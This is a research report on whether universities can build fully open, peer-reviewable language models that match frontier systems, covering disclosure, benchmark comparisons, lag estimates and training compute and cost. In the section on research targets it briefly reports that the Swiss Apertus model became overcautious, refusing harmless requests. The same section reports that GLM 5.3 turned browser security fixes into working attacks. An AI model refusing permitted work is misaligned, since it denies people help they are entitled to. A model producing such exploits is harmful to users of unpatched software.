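# Can academia build peer-reviewed AI models comparable to frontier systems, and what would it take?

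## What the question asks and how universities fell behind

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and also write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. These companies also do much of the testing that the public relies on to know how safe the models are, and they decide how much of it to publish.

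Whether universities and public research bodies could offer an alternative depends on two questions. The first is whether a university, a national laboratory or a group of them can build a model as capable as the companies' best. The second is whether its builders can open its development and their safety claims to independent experts who are able to check them. The answers can differ, since a public laboratory could build a strong model and keep its data secret, or a university can publish every detail of a model that is too weak to teach anyone much about the systems people worry about.

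Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The term has no fixed threshold, so last year's frontier system may be ordinary now. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, call "frontier" more of a marketing term for whichever model is newest. That is a fair description of how people use the word, but frontier models do differ from others in capability.

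### How a language model is made

A language model reads and predicts tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Given some tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text of T tokens as a product of such predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

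Here x_t is the token at position t, and each factor is the model's probability for that token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

The probabilities come from a very large calculation whose adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Pretraining sets them. The training program takes a passage from the data, compares the model's prediction at each position with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, then repeats the process with more text. By the early 2020s, leading models were processing tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

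Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The total grows with the number of parameters and tokens. Outsiders can often estimate it even when the developer doesn't disclose it, for instance from the type of chips and how long they ran. The parameter count alone has become a poor guide because a mixture-of-experts model has a routing component that sends each token through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters may therefore do only as much arithmetic as a far smaller one.

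A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training makes the model usable. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where success earns a higher score, until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools such as a web browser. Much of what people mean by a model's safety, such as its refusal to help with a weapon, comes largely from this stage. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and anyone with a series of them can trace when an ability or habit appeared.

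### What outsiders get to see

A reviewer who wants to check a developer's account of all this can get no further than the release allows. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sorts models by what the developer hands over. (Nathan Lambert helped build OLMo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.)

A closed model, such as GPT or Claude, stays on the company's servers. Outsiders send it text and read the reply, and the company can change or withdraw the model between experiments. With an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models, anyone can download the parameters and, with enough hardware, run the model, examine its internals and train it further. However, the training data are usually secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the model was trained on a test's questions.

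A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe, and usually intermediate checkpoints, so another team could in principle repeat the whole process. Lambert calls this "open source". He also notes that openness is a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all. Fully open models matter most for scrutiny because only they let reviewers examine how developers built the model as well as how it behaves.

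Such releases are rare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or citations. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Withholding code makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit development and validate safety claims, according to Stanford HAI. Companies also disclose less about training data and parameter counts than they used to. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, fell from 58 to 40, according to a summary of the Stanford report from Fudan University.

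### How the lead passed to companies

Until 2014, academia produced more notable AI models each year than any other sector. In 2023, it produced 15 and industry produced 51. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from the same Stanford institute, credits academic researchers with nearly all of AI's core technologies, including AlexNet, the image classifier that came out of the University of Toronto in 2012. That is a little generous, since Google researchers developed the transformer, the design inside almost every current language model, in 2017.

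The newest count is far more lopsided. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 87 notable models from industry, 5 from collaborations between industry and universities, 2 from other bodies and 1 from academia alone. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so totals shift between editions of the report. The 15 and the 1 therefore come from slightly different data, but no plausible revision would close a gap of 87 to 1.

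Academia, however, publishes far more AI research than industry, with 68.1% of publications in 2024 compared with 11.5%. Industry's contribution to the year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, though growing secrecy may explain part of the drop. Universities still study AI on a large scale, but they have mostly stopped building the leading models.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson examined the causes in a 2023 article in the journal *Science*. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarizes their argument that modern AI research depends on computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers, and that industry increasingly dominates all three. Companies gather data by running their services. WhatsApp's users, for example, sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. The article uses model size as a proxy for computing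 power, and estimates that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. As evidence that academics did not simply prefer small models, it cites figures from Canada's national computing platform, where academic demand for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) had grown 25-fold since 2013 while supply met about a fifth of it.

The shortage stems from a lack of money. Klyman and colleagues compare over $340 billion of industry investment in AI in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US government agencies gave to academic AI research, a ratio of more than 225 to 1. This ratio overstates the gap because it compares private investment worldwide with one government's funding. The cost of a single model is better evidence. Google spent less than $1,000 on its first transformer model in 2017, and almost $200 million worth of computing on Gemini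 Ultra in 2023. Klyman and colleagues liken the cost of one such model to a university's annual operating budget. "You might worry that academics would get priced out," Thompson told MIT Sloan, adding that the research showed this happening.

New AI PhDs also shifted toward industry. In 2011 they were equally likely to go into academia or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry. In the United States and Canada, industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though the 2020 figure is still cited as if the trend had continued. A chart in the same report gives 62.75% for 2024 because it also counts graduates who are self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. Companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022 (288 against 280), while the number entering academic posts rose from 79 to 145.

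Stanford HAI reads these numbers as a challenge to the idea of an academic "brain drain". That seems right for new graduates, but the numbers are weak evidence about experienced researchers, and older evidence suggests that group did drain into industry. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, and the best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than their academic counterparts. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study reports that those who left academia for good went on to write 65% fewer papers a year and file far more patents. Their departures therefore reduce the published research available to everyone, as well as the number of researchers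 at universities.

In other fields, universities do the basic research and companies apply it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson doubt that AI can divide the work this way, because the same large models serve both purposes. The transformer, for example, was an advance in basic research that companies used in their models almost at once. Some useful and harmful properties also appear only in large models, so universities that cannot build such models have trouble studying these properties.

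Klyman and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that no university could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. The consultancy BCG disagrees. It estimates that about ten universities have the technical depth, capital and scale to compete with leading companies at the frontier of model development. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the single academic model of 2025, or with BCG's own advice that universities need not attempt to compete at the cutting edge.

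### Two early answers: BLOOM and Pythia

Some researchers tried to build open alternatives while the gap was still narrower. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China at the start of the decade. BigScience then built BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters, roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from two years earlier. The project began with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and grew out of a partnership between French language researchers and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly, in 30 working groups. They trained BLOOM on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, partly because most existing models had learned mainly from English. They wanted to produce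 a public model that performed comparably to recent systems and to record how a large group had made it. Pythia, which EleutherAI released in April 2023, had a different purpose. Lambert describes it as a suite of models of different sizes for research on scaling, or how models change as they grow. A family of comparable models is more useful for that research than one very strong model.

### Who chooses the tests

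Companies publish test results, but the developer of a model usually chooses the tests by which the public judges it, and stands to gain from the outcome. Stoltz and colleagues describe how a comparison can favor the developer's model without anyone falsifying a number. Developers can report only the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring) on which their model does well, and can choose which rivals to compare it with. They also tend to test the rivals themselves, and an awkwardly worded prompt or an answer cut short will lower a rival's score.

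Unfairly weak comparisons are common enough to matter. Stoltz and colleagues cite a team that re-examined seven papers reporting that models reasoned better after reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards successful answers. The team found no such improvement, because the papers had scored the original models too low. Two other researchers reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than conventional numerical methods, and found that 60 had understated how well the conventional methods perform.

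The seven research papers show that academics, like companies, make their own methods look better than they are. Publication in a journal doesn't guarantee that a claim is right either. *Nature* published a Google DeepMind team's claim to have discovered 2.2 million materials, but researchers who later reviewed them found "scant evidence" of anything new or useful. The error in the seven papers came to light because other people had published scores for the same models.

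Safety claims about closed models rarely get that kind of check. Journal referees have examined DeepSeek-R1, but it is an open-weight model. When a company says its closed model gives no real help towards making a biological weapon, the company has usually picked the questions and decided what counts as a pass. An outside scientist who doubts the result has neither the weights nor the training data needed to find out why the model passed.

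## Deciding what counts as comparable and measuring the distance

A university that trained its own model could give such a scientist both the weights and the data. But findings about one model carry over to another only if the two are alike in the relevant ways, so a project must first decide how capable its model needs to be. It could set one of three targets.

The most ambitious target is parity, which means matching the best closed model on the same date. Reviewers could then study a new danger in an openly built model at about the time the public encounters it in a commercial one. People who need the strongest model would also have a public alternative. But parity is hard to reach and harder to keep, because companies release new models so often. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April.

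Delayed parity means reaching the same level as frontier systems some months later. This is enough for work that doesn't quickly become outdated, such as reproducing a published result, tracing how an ability arises during training, or teaching students to build large models. It comes too late for warning people about a system released last week. Its value depends on the length of the delay, since a model four months behind the frontier resembles current products much more than one two years behind.

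A project could instead aim for a research threshold, meaning enough capability to show the behavior a study is about, regardless of where the frontier is. For some behaviors the threshold is low. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public model that is well short of the frontier but still became overcautious as post-training went on, refusing more and more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Other behaviors need a much stronger model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A model that cannot do this at all is little help in studying how to prevent it.

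For most safety research, the threshold seems the most sensible of these aims because it ties the model's size to a research question. But the threshold keeps moving, because each time the companies' models acquire a new behavior, the threshold for studying it starts near the frontier.

Some academics have narrowed their ambitions further. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) write that it would be unreasonable for their group at the University of Waterloo to compete with frontier labs across the full range of capabilities. They are instead building fully open models for search, starting with a reranker, which scores how relevant a document is to a query. Most of the experiments needed only a handful of GPUs, and the model is competitive with rerankers that other teams built on open-weight models. An ordinary computer science department can therefore achieve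 this kind of comparability, but a reranker cannot stand in for a frontier system in a dispute about safety.

### The yardsticks and their weaknesses

The simplest way to compare models is by their scores on a single benchmark, but a benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near the top. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, separated models well when GPT-3.5 was tested on it in December 2022. Within 16 months the best models had effectively solved it, according to RedMonk (2026), and by late 2024 DeepSeek's open-weight model matched Claude Sonnet at about 96%.

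A score also depends on how the tester ran the test. Cutting answers short can make the score misleading, and Xu and colleagues list other problems. The grading program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a single run on a small test is mostly noise. Xu and colleagues drop any benchmark whose published scores they cannot reproduce.

Even so, one of their results looks odd. K2-V2, a fully open model from Abu Dhabi, gets 88.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, level with Meta's Llama 3.3. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey simple instructions, K2-V2 gets 31.1% and Llama 90.2%. Xu and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning for every model, but K2-V2's builders designed it with reasoning in mind. The low score may reflect that mismatch more than the model's ability.

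Combined indices reduce dependence on any one test. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they took different tests. GPT-5 scores exactly 150. Scores are given to one decimal place, but the intervals around them can span more than 10 points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5. The intervals overlap, although few people would doubt that GPT-5.5 Pro is stronger.

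The other widely quoted index comes from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that runs the tests itself. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, explains version 5.0, which gives equal weight to four categories:

$$I=\tfrac{1}{4}\,(K+C+S+G)$$

K is knowledge work, C coding, S science and G general ability, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Mistral Large 4, for example, scores 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average to about 26. The average alone doesn't show that the model scores about three times as high on knowledge work as on science. The tests are also mostly in English, so a model gains little on the index by covering many languages, which several public projects specialize in.

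Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, which keeps its index informative but means that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. None of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 appears unchanged in version 5.0. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, recorded a score of 52 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B in August 2026. The fully open project K2 Horizon, released in September, scored 31. The tests listed with K2 Horizon's score match the later version 4.3, so part of the 21-point gap comes from the change in tests.

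An analyst can express the distance in months by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. People find this easier to grasp than index points. But the lag only measures how old the matched score is. It doesn't measure how long catching up with today's leader will take, which nobody can observe yet.

### From closed to open-weight models

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, three days before GPT-5.5 Pro, and it scores 7.8 points lower. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5, slightly more than Kimi, five months before Kimi's release.

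In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concludes that the gap has widened slightly, but the evidence for this is thin. The earlier estimate was 7 points, which Epoch AI likened to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the table accompanying the newer estimate, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The scores have evidently shifted between editions, and a one-month change in the lag is small compared with that shift.

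Other measures give similar figures for general capability. The blogger yaroslavvb applied the lookup method to the Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2.2 and 3.4 months for the leading open-weight models of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model 3 points behind the closed leader on that index in September 2026, and 5 points behind on the ECI. Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle, so its size depends on who released a model most recently.

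Mozilla also estimated a lag from data by METR, a research organization that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate is 4.4 months. With the task length of closed models doubling every 5.5 months, that lag corresponds to a ratio of

$$2^{4.4/5.5}\approx 1.74$$

Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind could complete tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and the calculation should count as a rough check on Epoch AI's number.

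Particular skills can lag by more than the four-month average. Epoch AI finds open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, and about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Mozilla reports near parity on work in a computer terminal, but a wide gap at finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to a single measure of distance because it conceals which capabilities are behind. This matters for safety work, since a public project that wants to study cyberattacks would underestimate its task if it planned around the average instead of the cyber figure.

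None of these estimates is for models whose development outsiders can review. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

### From open-weight to fully open models

The clearest estimate of the remaining distance comes from Marin, an open-development project of Stanford University researchers and the non-profit Open Athena. In October 2026 it released Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

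The estimate is the project's own, but it is unusually easy to check because Marin publishes its rules for testing and comparing models. It depends on Snowball being about as good as GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is dated 5 August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball, a gap that fits the upper end of the range.

"About as good" here means that the difference between two models is not statistically significant. Feuer ranks Snowball and its peers on every benchmark and averages each model's ranks, so a lower number is better. Snowball averages 8.13 and GPT-OSS 8.93, a gap well below the 4.14 ranks needed for significance. The test also could not have separated Snowball from a model three ranks better, so the range of nine to fifteen months is less certain than it looks.

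Feuer also compares the models after adjusting for the amount of computation used to train them. Snowball then has the best average rank, 5.18 against 8.29 for the smaller GPT-OSS model, though its lead over the runner-up is not statistically significant either. Feuer calls the science behind this adjustment immature. If the result holds up, it would suggest that Marin's methods are competitive and that much of the lag comes from having less computing power.

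A second fully open project gives a similar range. In December 2025, K2 Team (2025) claimed in *K2-V2* that its 70-billion-parameter model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B. Lambert dates the Qwen2.5 family to September 2024 and Qwen3 to April 2025, so by this account K2-V2 had overtaken an open-weight model that was fifteen months old and come close to one that was about seven months old. These are again the builders' own claims, but the results of two unrelated teams imply a similar distance, which is some reason to believe it.

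### Why the two lags do not add up

The four-month and nine-to-fifteen-month estimates cannot be meaningfully added to put academia thirteen to nineteen months behind the frontier, because they compare different sets of models. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight model of any size with the best closed one. Leading open-weight models include GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. Feuer compares Snowball only with models of about its own size. Neither estimate includes the gap between the best small open-weight model and the best large one.

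GPT-OSS gives a rough idea of what the sum leaves out. Its larger version scores 140.8 on the ECI, while OpenAI's closed o3-mini, released in January 2025, scores 141.6. If Snowball is as good as the larger GPT-OSS, it reached in October 2026 a level that closed models had reached at least 21 months earlier. The lag could be longer, because the only GPT-OSS model that Feuer identifies by size is the smaller one, or it could be as short as about fifteen months if the larger model's true score is at the top of its interval, which runs from 135.3 to 148.0.

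The handicap of being small evidently varies a lot from one model to another, so no fixed correction for size would make the sum valid. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, Willison had noted that Qwen 3.8 27B was only one point behind GLM-5.2, a model 28 times larger. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a model of 27 billion parameters can run on one large GPU.

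A large fully open model does not necessarily have the same lag as Snowball. Running it and the leading closed models on the same tests would show whether it does.

### What the fully open models score

Xu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of fully open models. They tested their own model, Apertus 1.5, which comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, alongside the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1, K2-V2 and the European model EuroLLM. The open-weight models in the table are Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. All scores are percentages, measured with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

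| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 49.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 58.2 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 43.2 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
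| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 51.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |

On every test, both open-weight models beat every fully open one, including those more than twice their size. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail their open-weight peers. If anything, the table understates the gap, because Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026 and the newer Qwen 3.8 27B was already available when they wrote the report. They used it to generate some of their experimental training examples. The table includes no closed models, so it offers no direct comparison with the frontier.

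The size of the gap depends on the skill. Xu and colleagues also tested the models as they stood after pretraining, this time including Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model. On everyday language understanding, the best fully open model averages 70.8% and Qwen3.5 averages 73.3%. Across tests in many languages, the gap is about one point. It is much wider on factual knowledge, where Olmo 3, the best fully open model, scores 51.5% and Qwen3.5 scores 67.7%, and on reasoning, mathematics and code, where Olmo 3 again leads the fully open models with 67.5% but Qwen3.5 scores 82.8%. Marin's model scores 49.7% on factual knowledge and 57.8% on reasoning, mathematics and code, while Apertus 1.5 scores 47.3% and 58.3%. Fully open models have therefore nearly caught up in handling language but remain well behind in factual knowledge and reasoning, the abilities that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

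The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, is a partial exception. It scores 87.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 84.3% for Qwen3.5 9B, and it beats every other model in its class. But on MATH-500 it scores 51.2%, compared with 87.2% for Qwen.

Turning reasoning on changes the ranking of the fully open models. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the larger Apertus model solves 21.7% of the problems, while the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 solves 78.8% and K2 Think V2, a reasoning model from K2-V2's builders, solves 74.6%. The Apertus team improved its model on nearly every test within a year, but the model is still far behind other public projects on hard reasoning. Olmo's latest generation is almost a year old. Lambert's October 2026 list of key fully open models ends with Olmo 3, from November 2025.

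K2 Horizon is the most serious attempt so far to match large commercial models. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released it in September 2026. The largest version has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model's accompanying page, compares it with contemporary open-weight and closed models. Selected scores follow, all in percentages except GDPval-AA, which uses a chess-style rating.

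| Test | K2 Horizon | MiniMax-M3 (open-weight) | GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | GPT 5.6 Luna (closed) | Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 1,441 | 1,380 | 1,498 | 1,569 | 1,584 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal) | 70.2 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Toolathlon (use of software tools) | 65.3 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 92.9 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
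| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 3.7 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 16.9 |

MiniMax-M3 is the fairest comparison for K2 Horizon, with 428 billion parameters and the same number active as K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon wins ten of the 18 tests on IFM's full list and loses eight. At this size, a university institute has roughly matched a company's open-weight model, which Snowball's lag and the Apertus results gave no reason to expect. GLM 5.2, which is twice as large, beats K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 tests with scores for both models, and Claude Sonnet 5 beats it on 13 of 15. IFM describes K2 Horizon as competitive with closed frontier models, which is defensible for tool use but a stretch for expert questions and physics.

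IFM's choice of comparison models also makes K2 Horizon look closer to the frontier. IFM left out Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and Sol, a stronger relative of Luna. Mozilla reports scores of 88.3% for Kimi K3 and 88.8% for Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so K2 Horizon trails them by about 18 points, compared with the 8 to 11 points in IFM's table. Most of Mozilla's figures come from the developers, whose test settings may differ from IFM's, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

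Independent evidence is sparse. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the score of 31 mentioned earlier, against a median of 18 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. K2 Horizon is well above the typical large open-weight model, but that median includes old models and is not hard to beat. Older fully open models tend to disappear from the rankings, which makes it difficult to track the progress of fully open models on any one scale. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2*, for example, lists that model as deprecated and shows no current index score.

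It is also unclear whether K2 Horizon is fully open yet. The university, MBZUAI (2026), announced at the launch that every version came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But on its page for the largest version, IFM says that it has released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". For the version with 32 billion parameters, IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* offers only a first-stage checkpoint, with the final one still to come. Until outsiders have the data and code, K2 Horizon is only an open-weight model, and the strongest models whose development they can examine are the smaller ones.

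## Working out the compute and the money

Outsiders can estimate the compute behind a model from two numbers, which open projects publish:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

C is the total number of FLOPs, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires when the model trains on one token. To make the prediction, the program multiplies the parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backward from the error, with one calculation to find how the parameter should change and another to pass the error to the previous layer. Each of these takes a multiplication and an addition, bringing the total to six. A trained model skips the backward steps when it reads or writes text, so it needs only about two operations per parameter per token.

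The first Apertus model with 70 billion parameters is the simplest example because it is dense, meaning that every parameter works on every token. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, report training it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs. The rule gives

$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

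where 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. Marin's newest model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026, so its total is

$$6\times(23\times10^{9})\times(18\times10^{12})\approx2.5\times10^{24}$$

Marin's mixture-of-experts model has nearly eight times as many parameters as Apertus but needed only about 40% as much computation. Most builders of large models now use this design because of that efficiency.

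A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ for the same run. It also gives the planned number of training tokens as 18.75 trillion. Using that number raises the rule's estimate to 2.6 × 10²⁴, which explains nearly half of the difference. The rest is probably computation that the rule leaves out, mainly attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in the passage. An error of a few percent hardly matters here, because the runs below differ by factors of hundreds.

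Three company models provide a comparison for the public ones. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes Trinity Large, an open-weight model from an American start-up. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* covers Inkling, a much larger open-weight model from another American start-up. The figures for DeepSeek V3.2 come from *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft hosted on Hugging Face. The totals in the last column are calculated from the reported figures.

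| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion | 16 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

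More compute doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Apertus has the second-largest compute total in the table, yet its successor was well behind smaller open-weight models in the previous section. But the public runs are at least roughly comparable in compute to the companies' open-weight runs.

The largest closed training runs use far more compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, the largest estimate published for any model as of September 2025. That is about 185 times the total reported for Marin 535B and 45 times the total for Inkling.

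Grok 4 is now an old point of comparison, and developers rarely disclose the compute behind newer closed models, but their machines give some idea of what is possible. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300s. Nvidia has sustained 1,060 trillion operations per second on each GB300 while training a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 of them, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news report. At that rate, the GB300s in Colossus 2 could match Grok 4's total training compute in about 12 days. In practice, each chip would run somewhat slower at that scale, and SpaceX would need many of the chips for other work. Even so, a training run with several times Grok 4's compute is now feasible.

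### From operations to dollars

Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, so a training run costs the number of GPUs times the hours it takes times the hourly price per GPU.

Published accounts differ slightly on the number of GPUs for Marin. 虎嗅网 reports 11 racks of 72 GB200s, which would be 792. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives 768, a first-hand figure, since Larry Dial led the model's design. The extra 24 may have been spares, though neither source mentions any.

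Dial planned for about 80 days of training, which fits the actual dates. Marin launched the run in the second half of August and finished nearly four weeks before the 1 December completion date given in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Dividing the run's FLOPs by its GPU-hours gives an average of about 470 trillion operations per second per GPU. NVIDIA reports 606 trillion from a short earlier test of a similarly designed DeepSeek model on 256 GB200 GPUs. A ten-person team therefore reached about three-quarters of the chipmaker's speed, so bad engineering doesn't explain the gap with frontier systems.

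*What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* lists cloud prices of $36 an hour for eight H100s, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, and $74 an hour for eight of the newer B200s. That is $4.50 and $9.25 per GPU-hour. The paper doesn't list prices for the GB200, B300 or GB300, so the table below uses the B200 price for them too. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| Run | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Total |
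|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford PSI-32B | 192 H100s | 30 | 138,000* | $4.50* | $0.6 million* |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 H100s | about 56 | 1.38 million* | $4.50* | $6.2 million* |
| Marin 535B | 768 GB200s | about 80 | 1.47 million* | $9.25* | $13.6 million* |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 1.62 million* | $9.25* | $15 million* (reported: about $20 million) |
| Grok 4-sized run at Marin's speed | 154,000 GB200s* | 80 | 296 million* | $9.25* | $2.7 billion* |
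| Grok 4-sized run at Nvidia's speed | 68,000 GB300s* | 80 | 131 million* | $9.25* | $1.2 billion* |

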